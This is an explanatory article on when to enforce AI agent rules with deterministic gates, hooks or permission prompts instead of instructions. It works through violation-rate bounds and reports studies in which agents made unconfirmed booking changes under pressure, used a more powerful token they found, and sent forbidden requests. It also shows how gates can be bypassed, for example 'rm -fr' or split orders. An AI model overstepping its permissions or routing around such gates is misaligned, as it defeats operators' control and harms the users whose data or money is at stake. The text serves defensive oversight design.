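To decide whether to leave a rule to the model or enforce it with a deterministic control, an operator needs to know the rule's violation rate, how often the rule will apply, and how much harm a violation would do. A deterministic control, or gate, is a check in ordinary software that allows or blocks an action by fixed criteria, whatever the model decides.

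### A procedure in five steps

1. Estimate an upper bound on the violation rate per opportunity, using tests that resemble the real work.
2. Multiply it by the number of opportunities expected in a year.
3. Multiply the result by the harm that one violation would do.
4. Compare this with the yearly harm that the operator can tolerate. If it is lower, leave the rule to the model.
5. If it is higher, ask whether software can check the rule. If so, a gate can block the action or hold it until a person approves. If not, the operator can restate the rule more often, monitor the agent or take away the tool.

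The procedure uses an upper bound on the violation rate because the best estimate after a test with no violations is zero, which would make the expected harm zero no matter how severe a violation would be.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions in a test and asks first every time. The upper bound on its rate of unauthorised deletions is then 0.3%. At 30 deletions a week, or 1,560 a year, the agent could make up to 4.7 unauthorised deletions a year. If each one costs $2,000 to repair, the possible harm is about $9,400 a year. An operator who can tolerate only $500 a year would need either a gate or a test of about 19,000 deletions in which the agent always asks first.

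If a single violation would be a disaster, such as deleting the only copy of a company's customer records, the operator needs to know the chance of at least one violation in the year, not the average harm. The clean test doesn't rule out a violation rate of 0.3%, and at that rate the chance is 1 − 0.997^1560, or 99%.

### What a clean test leaves open

If an agent breaks a rule at a rate of p per opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, it has a probability of (1 − p)^n of getting through n of them without a violation. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

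upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If an agent has 1,000 opportunities to break a rule and never does, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 3/1,000, or 300 violations in 100,000 opportunities. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Violations during the test also raise the bound. At 95% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.7 with one violation and 6.3 with two.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule for drug trials with no recorded side effects. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of agents. If the detector catches only 80% of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate after 1,000 opportunities with no detected violations rises from 0.3% to about 0.38%.

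Deletions in the same run may also not be independent evidence. If the 1,000 deletions came from only 50 runs, the bound could be as high as 6%. A test with no violations can't show how strongly violations cluster within runs, so it is more cautious to count runs rather than deletions.

Published zeros can be even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, giving the model 30 attempts at each, and in the Gemini report, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts per task. None of these counts can be used as n in the formula without further information. A "0%" without a denominator may not mean zero violations, because a developer that rounds to whole percentages would also report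 4 violations in 1,000 as 0%.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested a customer-service agent that had to get an explicit "yes" before changing an airline booking. With cooperative simulated customers, the agent, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, made no unconfirmed changes in 50 tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 6%. When the customers pushed back at the first request for confirmation, it made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 task-runs, or 23%.

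A tester should therefore calculate a separate bound for each condition that matters. If only 100 of the 1,000 clean deletions came after a compaction, the bound for that condition is 3%, ten times the overall figure.

### Why testing can't demonstrate very low risks

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft, where some equipment has to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a period of failure-free testing can justify. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

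t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. By the same rule, an agent that has made 1,000 deletions without a violation has a 39% chance of making the next 1,560, a year's worth, without one. This is higher than the 1% chance implied by the upper bound because it averages over all the violation rates consistent with the test.

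Someone who already has good reason to trust the system can claim more. But Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who expects a million hours before failure after testing for only a thousand must essentially have expected a million from the start. A good track record also adds limited confidence. If all n earlier products met the requirement, they estimate the chance that the next one will as (n + 1) / (n + 2). Five reliable versions of a model would therefore justify only 86% confidence in the sixth, even if the versions were similar enough to compare.

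In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that, for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, a test that runs until the first failure would last over a million years on average with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that a failure rate that changes during a mission needs even more testing, because the tester has to estimate it at each point in time. An agent whose hazard changes with context length or compaction also needs this extra testing.

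Very low risks are easier to test in agents than in flight-control software. Butler and Finelli found that such risks can be tested if a system rarely receives inputs in real use but can receive them quickly in a test. If an input arrives once a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. An agent may delete 1,560 files a year in real use, but a tester can stage that many deletions much faster in parallel sandboxes.

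Even so, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of any violation in a year is below 1% takes about 3 × 1,560 / 0.01, or 468,000, independent clean deletions. At 50 cents per test, that would cost $234,000, probably far more than writing a gate. Someone or something also has to check every result. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible, but that doubts about the test software and whether it judges results correctly then matter more. They also reject the idea that their argument sets one numerical limit for all systems. What a tester can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available.

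Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a repaired program must run for another long period without failures before anyone can be confident in it. A new model version or a rewritten system prompt raises the same doubt about an agent, and few operators will repeat half a million tests after each change.

### Attempts and effects

A gate doesn't make an agent more obedient. Bouke separates the two parts of the risk by writing the hazard of an action outside the agent's permitted scope as

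e = a × b

Here, a is the probability that the agent attempts the action and b is the probability that an attempt takes effect, so halving either one halves e. Instructions and training mainly lower a, while permissions, isolation and keeping passwords out of the agent's reach mainly lower b.

Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorised deletion at 2% of opportunities and nothing stops it. A reminder that halves the attempts lowers the risk to 1%. A gate that blocks 95% of attempts lowers it to 0.1%, and using both lowers it to 0.05%. Restating a rule can reduce the attempt rate considerably, as it did in the experiments on compaction, but proving that the rate has fallen to one in a million is much harder than blocking the action.

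The two parts can also affect each other. A blocked attempt doesn't end the run, so the agent may try again. If a gate misses 1% of attempts, an agent that makes seven independent attempts has about a 7% chance of getting at least one through. Later attempts may succeed more than 1% of the time if the agent tries other routes to the same result.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents both guidelines and purpose-built tools. Unwanted actions, such as editing unrelated files, fell by 52% in one agent framework and 32% in another. The researchers argue that the tools are essential because better prompts alone won't prevent such actions. The evidence is limited because the result doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the guidelines, and the models were old by late 2026. A reduction of a half or a third would also be far too small for a rule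 about irreversible actions.

### Why blocked attempts belong in the log

Once a gate stops every forbidden action, the number of completed violations stays at zero however often the agent tries. If a new model attempts ten times as many unauthorised deletions as the old one, the log of completed deletions will look the same. An operator who checks only that log won't discover the change until the gate fails or someone gives the agent a tool that the gate doesn't cover. A record of blocked attempts would reveal the change earlier, along with any legitimate requests that the gate wrongly refuses.

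The log should therefore still record blocked attempts after a gate is in place. The first attempt in each run should have its own field, because later attempts are partly reactions to the block.

Some gates make it hard to observe attempts to break a rule. Sikaroudi's gate withholds a tool until the agent may use it, so the agent has little chance to try. In one set of runs under pressure, the gated agent attempted an unconfirmed change only once, while the standard agent made such changes in 13 tasks. This difference doesn't show that the model had become more careful. To find out, a tester could leave the tool visible in a sandbox but block its use.

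### Instruction files, hooks and permissions

Instruction files don't enforce anything, so Anthropic directs users to a PreToolUse hook when they want to block an action regardless of what Claude decides. The harness runs the hook after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. The hook receives the details of the call and can refuse it. According to *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a developer's guide, a refusal holds even when the user has turned off permission prompts, but a hook's approval can't override a prohibition in the settings.

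Some of the hooks Anthropic offers aren't deterministic. They ask a Claude model to judge whether an action should go ahead when a fixed rule can't decide, and like any model judge, it can make mistakes. Hooks also run automatically with the user's credentials, and Anthropic warns that a malicious one could steal data.

Permission prompts leave the decision to a person, so their value depends on how carefully that person reads them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a finding that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but someone who almost always clicks "yes" may stop noticing the exceptions. If a person wrongly approves a fifth of the harmful requests, b is 20%.

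### Four coding agents and a rules file

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* set out to compare a written rules file with a gate. In this study, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules and had them work on small software projects. Three of the agents also faced situations that tempted them to cross a boundary:

- A server refused a request, and the documentation described an older route marked "do not use".
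- The agent's access token didn't work, but a more powerful one lay in a file nearby, along with instructions for a destructive command.
- Text in the project told the agent to send its token to another address.
- A file recommended an unknown software package that the task didn't need.

For the first three situations, Dhuri put a gate in front of the server that used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no model. Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. Without a gate, forbidden requests reached the server in 7 of the 45 runs in which agents had a file with no checkable rules.

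The study can't show whether the rules file reduced forbidden requests. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the gate was always in front of the server, both in the runs with the rules file and in those with no file, so only attempts can be compared. The difference between 3 and 2 attempts in 45 runs each is far too small to distinguish from chance. Dhuri's scoring program also counted only requests that reached the server, which would have given both groups a perfect score, so he had to recover the blocked attempts from the gate's records.

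All five runs that included an attempt came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code made no attempts in 30 gated runs, but that result is compatible with an attempt rate of up to about 10%. In one run, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests of four types.

The rules file may have influenced one kind of behaviour. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used the more powerful token it had found. In five runs with it, the gate blocked one attempt to use the token and no such request reached the server. The gate was also active in the runs without the file but, as Dhuri notes, a gate stops only what is on its list, and this list covered particular requests rather than use of the token.

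Written rules can interfere with legitimate work too. One line in the file told agents to make operations such as payments safe to repeat by requiring a unique key with each request. OpenAI's Codex CLI added this requirement to operations where the tasks hadn't asked for it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri wrote both the rule and the tests, and Codex CLI's reading of the rule was defensible.

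### A confirmation rule under pressure

Concordat, the software in Sikaroudi's study, controls which tools an agent can use based on the state of the conversation. The airline agent could always look up information, but it received the tools for changing bookings only after a customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Any other customer message removed those tools again. In the pressure test, customers first replied with something like "just do it and stop asking", and said yes only if the agent asked again.

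| | Standard agent | Agent with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5: task-runs with an unconfirmed change | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5: task-runs passed | 112 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1: tasks with an unconfirmed change | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1: tasks passed | 20 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros follow from the design because the gate and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". They show that the gate worked as written, but not that every customer really agreed. Sikaroudi acknowledges that the keyword test would accept "yes, but not that one". A confirmation button would be a better check.

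With Haiku, the gated agent passed seven fewer task-runs than the standard agent, a difference that could be due to chance. In 13 task-runs, only the standard agent passed. In 11 of those, the gated agent transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent made the change without permission. Part of the apparent loss in performance therefore comes from following the rule.

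Sikaroudi then told the gated agent to explain that it needed a clear "yes" and to ask again instead of transferring the customer. In the next test, which used GPT-4.1, the gated agent passed slightly more tasks than the standard agent and transferred fewer customers. Because the model had also changed, the new instructions may not explain the improvement. They are still a sensible addition to any gate, because an agent without instructions for handling the gate's refusal may give up too early.

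In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, 13 tasks had an unconfirmed change, but the benchmark's own scoring gave 8 of them full marks because the bookings ended up in the expected state.

### Rules that software can't fully check

Many standing instructions, such as one to be polite, depend on meaning. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four questions for deciding whether a written rule can become a software check. The table applies these questions to two rules.

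| Question | "Ask before you delete anything" | "Keep replies polite" |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program decide whether the agent followed the rule? | Yes, if it can recognise deletions and look up approvals | No |
| Is there lasting evidence for the program to examine? | Yes, if the harness records approvals | The reply itself, but a program can't judge its tone |
| Is there a clear point at which to check? | Before the deletion | Before sending the reply |
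| Would the check keep the rule's full meaning if someone deleted the sentence? | No, because the agent still needs to know that it should ask | No |

Huang and colleagues want to shorten prompts, so they leave a rule in the prompt if it fails any of the questions. An operator who wants to reduce risk can keep the rule in the prompt and also enforce the part that software can check. The prompt reduces attempts to break the rule, and the software check stops many of those that remain.

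If software can't check a rule at all, a model judge can review each output before it goes out. But the judge in the chatbot study by Canaverde and colleagues would hold back about one good reply in nine if every reply needed its approval. Having the judge flag replies for a person to read later is often better. If a violation would do serious harm, the operator can restrict the action instead, for example by letting the agent draft messages but not send them.

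### When the gate itself is wrong

A gate enforces what its author wrote, which may differ from what the author meant. For example, Anthropic's documentation includes a hook that refuses commands containing the text "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. The hook doesn't catch "rm -fr", which does the same thing, or a short Python program that deletes the files one by one. The example shows how hooks work and isn't a complete defence, but an operator who copied it could easily believe it prevented all deletions.

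Other rules have similar gaps. An agent with a limit of $500 per order can split a $900 purchase into two orders unless the gate also tracks the total. Gates can also contain ordinary bugs. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts when one agent passed part of its budget to another, so an agent could increase its own allowance.

The 3/n rule is little help in testing a gate. Dhuri's gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. If those were a random sample, the result would be compatible with the gate missing up to 24% of such requests. But a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request every time, so repeating a request provides no new information. It is more useful to try as many different ways of performing the forbidden action as possible. Limiting the agent's access is often safer than listing forbidden commands, because an agent without permission to write to the payroll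 folder can't edit it with any command.

The decision should also account for the legitimate work that gates block. If a deletion gate wrongly refuses 2% of 1,560 requests, and each refusal wastes $20 of someone's time, the gate costs about $620 a year. That would be worth paying to avoid a possible $9,400 of damage, but not to avoid $300.

### Whether better models make gates unnecessary

Some checks remain after the problem that prompted them is gone. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded mistakes by the agents that maintained his personal files, along with the rules and checks he added in response. He then replayed five old mistakes on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the fixes. The agent finished four of the five tasks. In three, the old mistake didn't happen even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent again left outdated counts in the documentation when there was no check, and the check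 caught them every time it was present.

He ran each version only three times, and three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The results are a good reason to retest old rules, but not to remove a gate that protects against serious harm. The number of blocked attempts is better evidence for that decision. If a new model makes no forbidden attempts in 10,000 real opportunities, the upper bound on a is 0.03%, and the operator can repeat the calculation with that figure. Even then, there may be little reason to remove a gate that is easy to run and rarely blocks legitimate work.

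### Five rules and five decisions

Suppose an operator tests an agent on 1,000 independent opportunities for each of five rules and can tolerate $1,000 of harm a year from violations of each rule. All the figures in the table are hypothetical.

| Rule | Violations in the test | Upper bound on the rate | Opportunities a year | Harm per violation | Possible harm a year | Can software check it? | Decision |
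|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before you delete any data | 0 | 0.3% | 1,560 | $2,000 | $9,400 | Mostly | Require approval |
| Spend no more than $500 a day | 0 | 0.3% | 5,000 | $300 | $4,500 | Yes | Block |
| Email only addresses at our company | 2 | 0.63% | 10,000 | $500 | $31,500 | Yes | Block |
| Begin every function with a comment | 50 | 6.3% | 20,000 | $0.50 | $630 | Yes | Leave to the model |
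| Keep replies polite | 20 | 2.9% | 10,000 | $10 | $2,900 | No | Restate and monitor |

Deletions need approval because some of them are legitimate and only a person knows which. Thirty requests a week are few enough for someone to read properly. The operator can also reduce the harm by having the software move files to a recoverable folder instead of erasing them.

The spending and email rules had few violations or none, but the test was too short to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both rules are easy to enforce. The spending gate has to add up all the day's orders, and the email gate has to compare the whole domain, since a search for "company.com" would also accept "company.com.example.org". Asking a person to approve all 10,000 emails would be slow and encourage careless approval.

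The comment rule is the only one the operator can leave to the model. The agent broke it more often than any other rule, but each violation does little harm. A free tool that adds the comments automatically would still be worth using.

For the politeness rule, the operator restates the instruction before each reply and repeats the test. If violations drop from 20 to 4 in 1,000, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.9% and the possible harm is about $900 a year, just below the limit. Because the margin is so small, people should keep reading a random sample of replies. If the rate rises again, the agent can draft replies for a person to send.
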